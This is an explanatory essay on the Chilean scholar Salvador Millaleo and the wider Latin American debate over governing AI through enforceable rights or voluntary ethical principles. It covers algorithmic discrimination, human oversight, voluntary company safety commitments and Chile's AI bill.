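# Salvador Millaleo and the case for governing AI through rights rather than ethics

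## Who Salvador Millaleo is and what the public record contains

Salvador Millaleo Hernández is a Chilean lawyer and sociologist who teaches at the University of Chile's Faculty of Law. He works on Indigenous rights, human rights and the internet, and describes himself as a Mapuche lawyer. The Mapuche are an Indigenous people of southern Chile and Argentina.

His work is related to a dispute about how to govern artificial intelligence (AI) and neurotechnology, meaning devices and methods that record or alter brain activity. One side wants to base the rules on fundamental rights, which are set out in a constitution or human rights treaty and which a person can invoke against the state and sometimes against companies. The other puts more trust in ethical principles, such as those in company codes and most international recommendations, which are not legally binding. Millaleo has not taken a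 position on AI or neurotechnology in any known article, talk or interview. His published work, which spans about a decade, covers related problems, chiefly the power of private companies over what people can do online and the obstacles that keep some groups from using digital media at all.

### Career

Millaleo comes from Talca, in central Chile, and moved to Santiago when young. Part of his family is from Araucanía, the southern region where much of the conflict between the Chilean state and Mapuche communities takes place. He studied law at the University of Chile, finishing in 1999, and earned a doctorate in sociology from the University of Bielefeld in Germany in 2009. He is now a professor in the Department of Legal Sciences at the University of Chile's law faculty and a researcher at the faculty's Human Rights Center. The university promoted him to associate professor in March 2025.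 He has also taught at the Chilean universities Diego Portales, Alberto Hurtado and Andrés Bello, and directed the Indigenous rights programme of the Chile 21 Foundation.

Besides teaching, Millaleo has held many public roles. Digitally Connected's undated biography, *Salvador Millaleo*, describes him as a researcher in law and technology, a legislative adviser in Congress and a member of the Citizens' Council of Observers, which monitored an earlier attempt to replace Chile's constitution. In 2019 he joined the council of the National Human Rights Institute, Chile's public body for promoting and protecting human rights, for a term running to 2025. He also advised the Constitutional Convention of 2021–2022, the elected assembly whose draft constitution voters later rejected.

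He also advised the Interior Ministry on Indigenous affairs under Minister Izkia Siches. In March 2022 Siches encountered gunfire when she tried to visit the Mapuche community of Temucuicui, and Millaleo resigned in the aftermath. In a July 2024 interview with the newspaper La Tercera about the state and the Mapuche, he said that the government of Sebastián Piñera had held more dialogue with the communities than anything seen so far. Technology figures in his academic writing but hardly in this public career.

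### An ethical principle and a fundamental right

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and its code of conduct promises that its products treat everyone fairly. A public agency buys the software, which ranks a qualified applicant near the bottom. She suspects her surname counted against her.

Under the code, she can write to the company. The company may investigate, ignore her, or answer that a ranking built on past hiring decisions is fair by the company's own definition. She cannot force a reply. The company wrote the code, decides what it means, and can change it.

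Now suppose the country's constitution guarantees equality before the law and lets individuals go to court over it. She can take the agency before a judge, who must rule on her claim. Depending on the country's procedure, the judge can make the agency explain the rejection, annul it and order a new decision. The agency did not write the guarantee and cannot withdraw it. She may still lose, because she has to find out that software played a part and then persuade the judge that the agency treated her worse than others without justification.

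It matters that a government agency turned her down, because constitutional rights bind the state first. If the employer had been a private firm, her case would depend on whether the country's courts apply such rights between private parties, or whether the legislature has banned discrimination at work. A rights-based approach to technology that private companies make and use has to deal with this gap.

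Lawyers call the company's code soft law, because it guides conduct without legal sanction, and the constitutional guarantee hard law, because courts or regulators can enforce it. Objections to governing AI by soft law are common in Spanish- and Catalan-language legal writing. Revista IDEES's *Intelligencia artificial i drets humans es necessiten mutuament* describes AI ethics as changeable, malleable and partial when used as a regulatory framework. It identifies Europe as the only region that was moving in 2023 towards rules closer to human rights. Jaramillo Romero (2025), in *Los principios del Derecho de la inteligencia artificial*, instead proposes principles of AI law that would themselves be binding. Even a general principle can be hard law if a court has the authority to apply it.

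Chile has so far leaned towards soft law in governing AI. Guerra (2026), in *Uso de la Inteligencia Artificial en el Estado chileno*, reviewed how the Chilean state uses AI, looking at administrative guidelines, ethical criteria for the judiciary and standards for algorithmic transparency. He found a gradual, sector-by-sector approach that relies more on official circulars, ethics codes and recommendations than on systematic legislation. The general principles of public law also apply to Chilean agencies, whether or not their decisions involve software.

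### Private companies as rule-makers

Millaleo's main argument about technology and power concerns the internet, not AI. In *Los intermediarios de Internet como agentes normativos* (roughly, "internet intermediaries as makers of norms"), Millaleo Hernández (2015) uses "intermediary" broadly, for anyone who carries out or facilitates transactions between other parties online, including access providers, hosting companies, search engines, browsers, payment services, online shops and social networks. He writes as a sociologist of law, interested in how bodies of rules affect relations of control between people.

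The article begins with a failed prediction from the 1990s, when many writers held that states could not govern the internet. They argued that governments had no physical control of the network, struggled to find anonymous users, and had courts whose authority stopped at the border. They expected the people who built and used the network to make their own rules, much as medieval merchants had. For a while this happened, as engineers, service providers and user groups worked out the technical protocols through documents called Requests for Comments, which anyone involved could discuss. Millaleo notes that these rules were mostly soft law.

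The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig distinguished four things that regulate behaviour: law, markets, social norms and architecture, which online means hardware and software. Millaleo adopts this scheme and concentrates on architecture. Courts deal with people after they break a law, but a program can make the forbidden act impossible, across borders and without a judge. Whoever writes the code therefore decides what users can do, and as fewer companies came to write it, that decision passed to them. A service also becomes more valuable as more people use it, so a large company tends to get larger and may end up setting the standard for a whole market. The early rule-makers had at least consulted users, but Millaleo sees new forms of control spreading without users' consent.

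Companies use this power for their own ends. Search engines decide which results come first. Video platforms and bookshops became publishers or struck deals with publishers, which gave them a reason to favour their partners' material and hold back competing free content. Filters based on a person's past searches can help that person find things, but according to Millaleo, companies often use them to shape people's preferences before catering to those preferences.

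Governments then realized that acting through the companies, which have names, addresses and money to lose, was less expensive than chasing millions of anonymous users. In what Millaleo calls co-regulation, the state sets a purpose, the company uses its technical control over users to achieve it, and the state keeps the power to intervene.

In 1996 the United States gave intermediaries a general immunity from liability for what their users posted, and in 1998 it added a conditional immunity for copyright. The European Union followed in 2000 with a conditional immunity covering all subjects, which protects a company that did not know about the illegal content or removed it promptly on finding out. The reasoning behind these laws was that immunity for companies also protected users' freedom, since a company that could not be held liable had no reason to read and censor what people wrote. In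 the following decade, courts and legislatures put pressure on intermediaries by removing some of this immunity.

In India, for example, guidelines issued in 2011 give an intermediary 36 hours to react to a complaint about content, and in most cases it removes the content without much questioning. But hubpages.com refused when a follower of the guru Nirmal Baba asked it to remove a blogger's attacks on the guru. The site advised the follower to contact the blogger and declined to hand over contact details without a judicial notice. The Delhi High Court held that the site had lost its immunity and ordered it to monitor its bloggers' posts for future defamation of the guru.

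Requiring companies to protect one person's privacy can reduce everyone else's. In 2008 a Paris court ordered the owner of fuzz.fr, a site where users voted on news links, to pay an actor €1,000, plus €1,500 in legal expenses, over a link to a story about the actor's love life. A company that wants to avoid such orders has to look at what its users send, and it may collect more data about them and keep it longer. Millaleo Hernández describes the companies' role as informal, private policing.

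The evidence for the trend is mixed, and the article itself reports much of the counterevidence. France's highest civil court decided in 2011 that fuzz.fr was only a host and not responsible. In 2014 an American appeals court overturned a ruling that had stripped the gossip site Dirty World of its immunity in a defamation case. Brazil passed a law the same year to strengthen protection for intermediaries, after a court had made Google compensate a 13-year-old for insults on its social network Orkut. The article also emphasizes criminal liability, although several of its cases, including the Brazilian one, ended in payments to the injured person. The cases better support the claim that states use liability to make companies act as enforcers than the claim that they do so mainly through criminal law.

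The article treats fundamental rights as limits on criminal liability. The new duties put privacy and freedom of expression at risk, and Millaleo expects the tension between access and control to grow, in Chile as elsewhere. He proposes no new right or court procedure. The article is still useful for the dispute between ethics and rights because it complicates the view that codes are weak and law protects people. India's guidelines carried legal consequences, and they gave companies a reason to delete content before examining it. Hard law can give a company more control over people, and a rights-based approach has to answer the separate question of whether it also gives those people a claim against the company.

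### Who can use digital media

Millaleo's other work on technology takes the users' perspective. In *Activismo digital en Chile*, a book written with Patricio Velasco, Millaleo Hernández (2013) studied online protest and citizens' initiatives in Chile. The book was part of a project by the Fundación Democracia y Desarrollo and the digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales to fill gaps in knowledge about social media activism and make it more effective.

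Millaleo Hernández later wrote about the Mapuche. *Activismo digital y la nación mapuche en Chile* opens with the optimism of the 1990s, when supporters of Mexico's Zapatista movement spread its declarations through their web pages and observers in many countries welcomed Indigenous peoples' use of digital communication. In the English version, *Digital Activism and the Mapuche Nation in Chile* (2020), he asks why the Mapuche case turned out less well than that optimism suggested. Mapuche activists quickly established themselves on the early web of static pages but had less success on social networks.

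Private power is one part of Millaleo's explanation. Chilean newspapers and television associate Mapuche protest with violence and even terrorism, and in doing so, he argues, they uncritically align the state's view with the interests of large companies in Indigenous territories. Online activists have to counter that portrayal. He also points to causes closer to the activists themselves. Human rights movements and digital activist groups have failed to join forces, and the Mapuche movement has essentialist tendencies, meaning that it tends to treat Mapuche identity as fixed. Finally, many Mapuche, whom Millaleo calls the most socially vulnerable group in Chile, lack adequate internet access and training.

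The last point also applies, with some caution, to legal rights. A right that works only when the injured person complains will least help people who cannot easily find out what happened to them or who lack the means to act on it. This argument is not in the chapter, which is about activism, but anyone who proposes enforceable rights as a remedy would have to answer it.

His other recent writing also concerns Indigenous politics and digital participation. Cairn.info's *Salvador Millaleo*, an author page on a French journal portal, lists a 2023 article in *Multitudes* on the Mapuche people in Chile and their invisibility. *Crowdlaw and Digital Parliament in Law-Making*, a January 2024 article by Soto Barrientos, Fuentes Bravo and Millaleo Hernández, examines how citizens have used digital tools to deliberate on new rules, including in Chile's attempts to write a constitution. "Crowdlaw" means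 opening lawmaking to the public in this way. The article concludes that the law should regulate both the deliberation and its effect on the resulting rules.

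## The case for enforceable rights

Lawyers who want binding rules for AI share Millaleo's worry about private companies making rules for everyone else. Piedra Alegría (2023), in *Anotaciones iniciales para una reflexión ética sobre la regulación*, quotes a warning from the Latin American Information Agency that AI developers are becoming the arbiters of constitutional rights. The argument for enforceable rights is roughly that the duties must be legal because automated decisions affect interests the law already protects. Ethical principles give an injured person nothing to enforce, as in the example of the job applicant, and the companies that write them often gain from keeping them weak.

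### From ethical principles to legal duties

Smart and Coddou (2024) report in *La intersección de la inteligencia artificial y los derechos humanos* that United Nations human rights bodies have held for more than a decade that the digital era needs no special charter, because existing human rights law applies in full. In Britain, for example, when the government cancelled school exams in 2020, the exams regulator, Ofqual, predicted students' grades with a statistical system. Muñoz Gutiérrez (2021) explains in *La discriminación en una sociedad automatizada* that the system gave a school's past results more weight than teachers' estimates. It relied more on teachers where groups were too small for reliable statistics, as was typical of expensive private schools. A strong student at a historically weak school could lose a university place because of other people's grades, and she could object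 by invoking the existing right to equality. Jaramillo Romero would nonetheless add new rights, including rights to internet access and to human control of AI.

Restating a right as an ethical principle can make it seem optional. In 2019 an expert group appointed by the European Commission issued ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. The guidelines cite the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is binding, but Piedra Alegría objects that they turn its contents into a list of values with no procedure for applying them. A company that finds non-discrimination on such a list may mistake a legal obligation for a matter of goodwill. He also finds the selection arbitrary, because nearly all the rights mentioned are civil or political, and cultural rights are missing. This criticism has a limit, because the Charter stayed in force, but companies and officials may still confuse its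 binding rights with the guidelines' ethical values.

Piedra Alegría supports the claim about companies' motives with examples. Google published seven AI principles in 2018 and set up an outside advisory council in 2019, but dissolved it about a week later because of one member's anti-LGBT activism. That year it also published a report for governments that argued against strict regulation. He also quotes Reid Blackman, a business ethics consultant, who wrote that companies invest in ethics because mistakes expose them to legal, regulatory and reputational risks.

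These cases show that companies have mixed motives, but not that their principles never work. A company that fixes a biased product to protect its reputation has still fixed it. Voluntary ethics is harder to rely on when the bias saves money and nobody outside the company notices. Blackman's list also includes legal risk, so voluntary ethics already depends partly on law. Companies that benefit from weak principles also benefit from weak laws. Piedra Alegría complains that the draft of the EU's AI Act left much of the protection of rights to suppliers.

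For the last step, Jaramillo Romero uses the legal philosopher Robert Alexy's definition of a principle as a norm that requires people to do something as far as the law and the facts allow. A judge can apply such a norm by degrees, weighing it against others. Jaramillo Romero finds six principles on which ethical and legal texts agree, and wants legislators to enact the principles of putting people first, transparency and beneficence. He leaves out equity, one of the six, apparently because he expects beneficence to rule out biased systems. That is an odd choice, since a rejected applicant would find it much easier to plead unequal treatment than a lack of beneficence. His model of binding law is the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights, which does include equality. Countries outside Europe can join it by invitation.

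Millaleo concludes from the harms AI has already caused that soft law is not enough. But some of those harms happened in countries with binding constitutions, so a law's content matters as well as whether it is binding. Piedra Alegría proposes that human rights duties should bind private companies directly, which would help people with complaints against a private employer or lender.

### Discrimination in Latin America

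Algorithmic discrimination is unjustified worse treatment of a group caused by an automated system, whether or not anyone intended it. It often comes from rules that look neutral. Software cannot measure creditworthiness or dangerousness directly, so designers use proxies, measurable stand-ins such as a postcode or a credit limit. If a proxy correlates with ethnicity, the software can disadvantage an ethnic group without recording anyone's ethnicity. Lawyers call this indirect discrimination.

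Muñoz Gutiérrez, a Chilean lawyer, argues that tests for this kind of bias have to suit the society where they are used. Much of the research on detecting it comes from the United States and concentrates on racism against Black people. A test that sorts people by skin tone could miss discrimination in a population with many intermediate shades, and the result would then be taken as evidence that there was none. In Latin America she would also check surnames, height and facial features, along with school, postcode and farm work, because colonial rule tied race to class. She adds that many people in the region see racism as a past problem and attribute unequal outcomes to luck or the market. People who believe this may never suspect discrimination and so never complain.

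In March 2021 she searched Google Images for "hombres chilenos" (Chilean men) and "hombres mapuches" (Mapuche men). The first search returned white, smiling men. The second included women and children, many of the people looked angry, and Google suggested "war" to narrow the search. This illustrates a stereotype, but two searches on one day cannot measure how common it is, and no one lost a job or a benefit because of them. Her detailed cases of automated decisions come from Britain and the United States. The argument for Latin American tests is plausible, but it rests more on the region's history than on measurements of systems in use there.

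Her remedy begins with a "relational principle" that she says all the Indigenous peoples of Latin America share. They understand a person through ties to a community and its surroundings, she says, and value mutual aid over competition. In law, the principle means judging equality by what happens to groups, because comparing one rich person with one poor person can't show that the same groups keep coming out worse. Equality law would then aim to dismantle whatever keeps those groups worse off, and a court would not ask whether anyone meant to discriminate. In technology, the principle means that communities should help design the systems they want and be free to reject others.

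The focus on groups suits algorithms because a pattern of errors can't be seen in a single case. Nor does it depend on the doubtful idea that so many peoples share one philosophy, since Muñoz Gutiérrez draws the same view of equality from the American political theorist Iris Marion Young. Muñoz Gutiérrez's definition of discrimination is harder to use in court. It comes from the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann, who holds that an act discriminates if it reproduces a social category in a morally objectionable way. Judges will disagree about what is objectionable, and a public agency needs to know beforehand what it must avoid.

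### An invented benefits system

Suppose a public agency uses software to decide who receives a benefit. The software wrongly rejects 100 of 1,000 eligible applicants in group A and 200 of 1,000 in group B. It treats gaps in an employment record as a sign of ineligibility, and people in group B have more gaps because they do more seasonal farm work.

All 300 people can complain of a mistake, because all of them qualified. Those in group B can also complain of unequal treatment, because at group A's error rate the software would have rejected only 100 of them instead of 200.

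The table compares what group B would get under an ethics code and under two versions of an equality right. The first version is Chile's 2012 anti-discrimination law as Muñoz Gutiérrez described it in 2021. The second adds the changes in a reform bill that was before Congress at the time.

| | Ethics code | 2012 law | 2012 law with the proposed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The agency or its supplier | A court | A court |
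| Who can bring a complaint | Anyone, informally | One victim at a time | Individuals, groups and non-profit organisations |
| What applicants must show | Nothing definite | The whole case, under a law that does not cover indirect discrimination | Plausible grounds for thinking the agency treated them differently |
| What the agency must show | Nothing | Nothing, unless the applicant proves her case | Its reasons, and that the measure was proportionate |
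| What applicants can get | Whatever the agency offers | A ruling without compensation, and a possible payment order if they lose | A ruling and compensation |

The 2012 law would do little for group B. An agency that took its ethics code seriously might do more, because it could recheck every rejected file within weeks, without a lawsuit. The equality right is clearly better for the applicants than the ethics code only when it covers indirect discrimination and requires the agency to explain its decisions.

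Even then, group B might lose. Each applicant sees only her own rejection letter. To find the two error rates, someone has to recheck the rejected files, which the agency holds, and know which group each person belongs to. The agency can also present the same figures more favourably by saying that the software approves 90% of eligible people in group A and 80% in group B, which sounds much less serious than an error rate twice as high. As Muñoz Gutiérrez points out, different measures of fairness can give completely different results in the same case, and the reform bill left the courts to decide how to assess statistical evidence.

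A British case shows that a legal claim can have an effect without a judgment. From 2015 the Home Office used a tool that sorted visa applicants into red, amber and green risk categories, with nationality as a significant factor. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, sued in June 2020, and the government withdrew the tool before a court heard the case. The charity had an easier comparison to make than group B would, because it could compare an applicant with someone in the same position who held a different passport.

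### Notice, reasons and evidence

Applicants cannot challenge software they do not know about. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Algoritmos en el Estado* (2025) reports that Chile's Transparency Council wants people to know how agencies use algorithms to make decisions, and to be able to dispute those decisions. Its examples include who gets priority for health care and who gets the last place at a state school. The Council's proposals are recommendations, so they are soft law on how to protect a right.

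An applicant also needs to know the reasons for a decision. If she learns that gaps in her employment record counted against her, she can send in her seasonal contracts, but a low score alone gives her nothing to answer. Jaramillo Romero cites a February 2025 judgment in which the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a person subject to a fully automated decision has a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure. In the same week, Colombia's Constitutional Court defined algorithmic transparency as the availability of information that lets people know how a system operates and assess its performance.

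Performance matters most for group B, because an explanation of one rejection does not reveal a pattern. Muñoz Gutiérrez wants claimants to learn why the designers chose a particular proxy, what other decisions they made and how the system produces unequal results, but she does not ask for every technical detail. Jaramillo Romero would go further and open the algorithms and source code to anyone who brings a legal action. But a table of error rates would probably be more useful to group B than the source code, since code alone does not show how often a system is wrong about real people.

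A claimant sometimes needs the data from which a system learned, and the supplier may claim that the data are trade secrets. In the American case *State v. Loomis*, a defendant could not examine how a commercial program had arrived at the risk score that the court considered at his sentencing. Although he had a constitutional right to due process and a court heard his claim, he did not get this evidence. The Wisconsin Supreme Court instead required that judges receive a warning about such scores.

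Azuaje Pirela, in *Intellectual property as a tool to promote transparency and prevent algorithmic discrimination*, suggests changing intellectual property law so that certain authorities can inspect systems to prevent, explain or reduce bias. This seems a sensible compromise because the supplier's competitors would learn nothing, but it helps group B only if the authority acts on its findings or passes them to the court.

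### Human oversight

Human oversight means a person's real power to check, correct or stop an automated system. Jaramillo Romero wants it to be a right, and imagines an official who mistakenly awards a public contract worth millions because a machine recommended it and machines supposedly do not err. In this example, the official signs the decision without really making it.

Muñoz Gutiérrez argues that software that advises an official is as risky for protected groups as software that decides alone, because people tend to trust an algorithm's judgment over their own when the two differ. Working conditions can make this worse. In the visa case, the claimants said that officials who disagreed with the tool had to do a lot of extra work.

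Suppose the benefits agency appoints a reviewer who has three minutes per file, sees only the score, and must write a report for every rejection she reverses but none for those she confirms. The agency can truthfully say that a human checks each decision, but she has no time to look for the seasonal contracts, and finding them would mean writing a report. If the right is to mean anything, she needs the whole file, enough time to read it, and the authority to reverse the result without a penalty. A court could also ask how often reviewers overturn the software, since reviewers who approved all 300 wrongful rejections would hardly be overseeing it.

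Even a capable reviewer can come in too late. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a program scores families from 1 to 20 for the risk of child abuse, and people then investigate families with high scores. The program draws heavily on records of public services, which poor families use more, and has little data about families who pay for private treatment. An investigator may judge each case fairly and still see mostly poor families. Only someone with authority over the program's design can correct that, so a right to have a person review one's own case is not enough.

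### Dependence on foreign systems and rules

Regulatory sovereignty is a country's or region's capacity to set and enforce its own rules for technology made elsewhere. Smart and Coddou say that Chile generally uses AI from abroad. They reviewed more than fifty international initiatives on AI regulation and found that the great powers dominate them. Chile has promoted human rights in its foreign policy since its return to democracy in 1990, but they find that it lags in both international debates about AI and its own regulation.

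Dependence affects the systems as well as the rules. According to Muñoz Gutiérrez, a few companies build most decision software and cannot afford to tailor it to each customer. Her example is leading health care systems trained on data from patients in three American states, who were not representative even of the United States.

Latin American jurists often look to Europe for rules. Peña Torres and Martabit Sagredo (2024) draw on European experience to suggest principles for a Chilean AI law. Smart and Coddou see a regional trend towards international standards and think it could strengthen Latin America's position in global negotiations. Countries can borrow rules and still keep control, as Europe did when it based its anti-discrimination rules on American disability law and then changed them to suit European ideas of social justice.

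Copying a rule without such changes can bring in its weaknesses. The draft AI Act required representative data for high-risk systems to reduce bias. Austria's public employment service used an algorithm that rated women lower if they had children to care for, were over 30 or were migrants. Piedra Alegría doubts that the data requirement would have helped in this case, and suspects that the cause was government policy towards these groups. Even perfectly representative data would still produce low scores for people whom the labour market treats unfairly.

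Individual rights give a country that depends on foreign AI suppliers some power to refuse a system, though they leave most of that dependence in place. If a Chilean court can order an agency to explain its decisions or stop using a system, the agency has a reason to demand error rates and records before it buys one. But a foreign supplier may decide that Chile is too small a customer to accommodate, and a court cannot supply the data, engineers and computers needed for a local alternative.

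Indigenous peoples also claim control over the data that goes into AI. *Derechos humanos y algoritmos* (2026) discusses data sovereignty under the heading of digital colonialism and treats it as part of the territorial rights of Indigenous and tribal peoples. In *El protocolo de los algoritmos de la IA*, Díaz Moya (2024) writes about Indigenous communities in Ecuador and regards AI as a system of knowledge and norms rooted in dominant cultures. On that view, a community may have reason to object even to a system that works as intended.

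Suppose a foreign company records speakers of Mapudungun, the Mapuche language, to build a speech program. Each speaker can consent to the use of her own voice, but not on behalf of everyone who shares the language. A collective right would let the community set conditions or refuse. Tying data to territory has the advantage that international law already recognises collective Indigenous rights to land. The community would still have to decide who represents it, and it would need a state willing to enforce its refusal against a company that keeps the recordings abroad.

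## The case for ethical principles and lighter regulation

Someone can accept that AI threatens people's rights and still doubt that courts are the best protection. In Chile, two groups raise such doubts. Supporters of AI ethics want to influence a system before it harms anyone, which lawsuits rarely do. Other critics accept some legal rules but oppose a single broad law on AI, and some of them also think it pointless to add ethical principles to existing law.

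### Ethics at the design stage

Engineers choose the data, the proxies and the number of mistakes they will tolerate long before a court hears a rejected applicant's case. Lolas Stepke (2024), who directs the journal *Acta Bioethica* and teaches at the University of Chile, argues in *A propósito de metáforas* that ethical guidance also tends to come late. He says international organisations and scientific societies mostly react to technologies already in use, with general rules on privacy, transparency and fair access that overlook the developers' motives. He proposes an "anticipatory" ethics that starts with the design and differs by field, since medicine, criminal justice and academic work raise different problems.

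In the hypothetical benefits system, a designer working this way would ask why some people have gaps in their employment records. Seasonal farm workers could explain the gaps, and she could drop the proxy before the software rejected anyone, without a lawsuit. But Lolas Stepke's complaint about generality applies to most declarations of principles as much as to laws, which makes it awkward for other defenders of ethics.

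Chile's national AI policy begins with a declaration of principles that the science ministry calls an ethical roadmap. The government adopted the policy in 2021 and updated it through a decree of April 2024, published in the official gazette as the Ministerio de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación's *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”* (2025). Under these principles, AI should serve people and sustainable development, and Chile should work on it with other countries and all parts of society. More detailed guidelines cover human control, safety, privacy, explanations, non-discrimination, the environment and accountability.

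The update drew on the recommendation on AI ethics that the 193 member states of UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted in 2021. Gobierno de Chile's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), the government's edition of the policy, explains that UNESCO created a method for judging how ready a country is to apply the recommendation, and that Chile was the first to use it. More than 300 people from all regions took part in 2023, and 640 answered an online consultation in early 2024. The policy runs to 2031.

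A policy like this can deal with problems that would be hard to take to court. The ministry gives the example of virtual assistants that help blind people use the web. If developers ignore the range of these users' needs, the assistants may fail on sites that don't follow accessibility guidelines. It would be difficult to say whom a frustrated user should sue, but a developer can fix the problem early.

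The ministry does not treat ethics as a substitute for law. Its guideline on discrimination refers to biases that the law already prohibits. It also wants ethical requirements in public purchasing and a comprehensive regulatory framework that respects fundamental rights. The purchasing requirements could give a principle some legal force without a new right. If an agency's contract requires the supplier to report error rates by group, the agency can enforce that term, although a rejected applicant usually could not.

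Lawyers who favour rights can reply that designers with no legal duty to prevent discrimination will often neglect to do so. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of people working on AI in companies and found progress. Many developers in early studies had never tested for fairness, but since 2023 more companies have had specialised staff and regular tests. Principles seem to have contributed, since Australian developers became more aware of these issues through their government's AI ethics principles. Yet more than 120 of the studies reported that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development.

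Developers appear to pay more attention to law than to ethical principles. European developers often traced their awareness to the EU's data protection regulation, and privacy came first in all four surveys that compared developers' priorities. But even in finance, health care and human resources, where privacy and anti-discrimination laws apply, a few studies found companies that formally required fairness tests but rarely assigned anyone with the expertise to do them. Most of the 161 studies relied on interviews and only two included controlled experiments, so they cannot separate the effect of law from that of principles.

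*Ethics by Configuration* (2026) looks at design more directly, through the instructions that programmers write for coding agents, which are AI systems that write software. The study found statements related to ethics in 39.4% of 40,079 instruction files from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In a close reading of 702 samples, fairness mainly meant accessibility and adapting software to different languages and regions. None of the samples mentioned discrimination. This omission is less serious than it looks because many of these projects may never make a decision about a person, but it still suggests that programmers won't raise discrimination unprompted.

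### Evidence on voluntary commitments

Companies' public promises offer a more direct test of whether voluntary ethics changes conduct. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House on AI safety, security and public trust. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for each company, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

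The results varied greatly by subject. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them advertise. Only Google and Inflection showed that they gave their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy.

These figures measure disclosure, and a company may keep a promise without publishing proof, especially on security. The White House had set up no way to check whether companies kept their promises. The figures also don't establish that the promises caused the companies' conduct. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

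At a summit in Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks, a commitment that is easier to check. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not done so. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Those industries have had decades to develop their methods, so low scores were likely. It is more telling that a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The researchers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification, and that many used phrases such as "may consider"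 for serious steps like pausing development.

The prospect of binding law seems to have improved the frameworks. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), five leading companies published fuller versions as American and European legal deadlines approached, though some still lacked numerical limits or truly independent audits. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, which also gives developers a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

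Outside reviewers could help if they had something definite to check. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that grades for vague commitments depend heavily on interpretation, and suggests first turning the commitments into specific controls. For example, it would be easier for a reviewer to check whether a company keeps a list of everyone with access to its model than to judge whether the company "protects" it.

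Together, the studies show that voluntary commitments produce some visible activity, mostly where it costs little or is good for business. They provide little evidence about Chile, where the typical complaint would come from someone who was refused a loan or a benefit.

### Objections to a broad AI law

The Catholic University's public policy centre published *Ley de inteligencia artificial*, a detailed critique of Chile's AI bill, in December 2025. The bill sets stricter rules for riskier uses. Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025) object that it ignores how foundation models, large AI models that serve many purposes, work. The same chatbot might answer a shop's customers or assist in surgery, so the danger depends on the setting. They compare a general AI law to a general law on electricity. They argue that the bill creates uncertainty that deters local investment and still fails to protect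 rights effectively.

The bill's defenders can answer that it classifies uses and does not regulate the models themselves, which is close to what these critics want. That answer is incomplete, because the bill's definition of "use" includes developing and testing a system, and at that stage the developer may not know what customers will do with it. The claim about investment has weaker support. The authors cite a 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, and comments on the bill from Amazon and an internet industry association, but they do not measure any investment that Chile has lost.

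Amunátegui and colleagues would replace the risk categories with rules for each sector and leave compensation to the courts. A person harmed by a private company's system would normally have to prove the company was at fault. Companies that followed recognised technical standards would get a "safe harbour": courts would presume they had taken proper care. Amunátegui and colleagues also want minimum testing and record-keeping duties for all AI, possibly set by law, which would amount to a small general AI law alongside the sector rules.

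They are much stricter with the state because a public agency is harder to hold responsible than a company. They would require agencies to register their systems and have them audited before spending money on them, and to give people understandable reasons for decisions. In the invented benefits case, these requirements might help group B more than a right to sue, since an audit comparing error rates could reveal the problem before anyone was rejected.

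In *La carrera por regular la inteligencia artificial*, González (2025) makes a broader case against regulating AI hastily. She writes for Faro, a research centre at Chile's Universidad del Desarrollo, and her main concern is the "pacing problem", that technology changes faster than legislatures can. The EU's AI Act is an example, because its first draft in 2021 did not anticipate generative AI and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models. González also compares the cost of compliance to a tax on research. She says large technology companies grew without such rules and can now afford to comply with them, while a new competitor may not be able to.

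She prefers soft law, regulatory "sandboxes" in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision, and laws that expire unless Congress renews them. She would first update general laws on consumer protection, data protection, intellectual property and elections. She expressly rejects leaving everything to the market.

Her evidence supports a more cautious claim than her title, which refers to a race to regulate. She reports that studies have found no consistent effect of regulation on innovation, because the effect depends on the type of regulation and the industry. Of 28 AI-related laws that countries passed in 2023, only two dealt mainly with AI.

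Supporters of the rights approach can object that an experiment with people's benefits may hurt those who never agreed to take part, and that an expiring law could leave them unprotected. This is a good reason to keep basic rights permanent, but a weaker reason to make the technical rules permanent, since an outdated testing method could miss the discrimination it was meant to find.

### Vague rights and slow courts

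A right to equality does not specify what engineers should build. To reduce group B's wrongful rejections, the engineers of the benefits system could relax the rule on employment gaps for everyone, but this would also approve more people who don't qualify. They could instead relax it only for seasonal workers, but this would mean treating two people with identical records differently. Both options involve equality, and the right does not determine which one the engineers should use.

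Ethics can fill in the missing content. The agency could consult farm workers and write a guideline that counts seasonal contracts as continuous employment, years before a court had to decide the question. Ethical promises can be just as vague as the right, and two of the researchers who scored the White House commitments initially disagreed on about a quarter of the answers, partly because of the wording. But that doesn't make the right any clearer. A stronger objection is that a regulator can turn the right into a specific standard, and that a judge should be able to reject the agency's guideline if it gives people too little. Engineers would still have to work with the guideline until the standard arrived.

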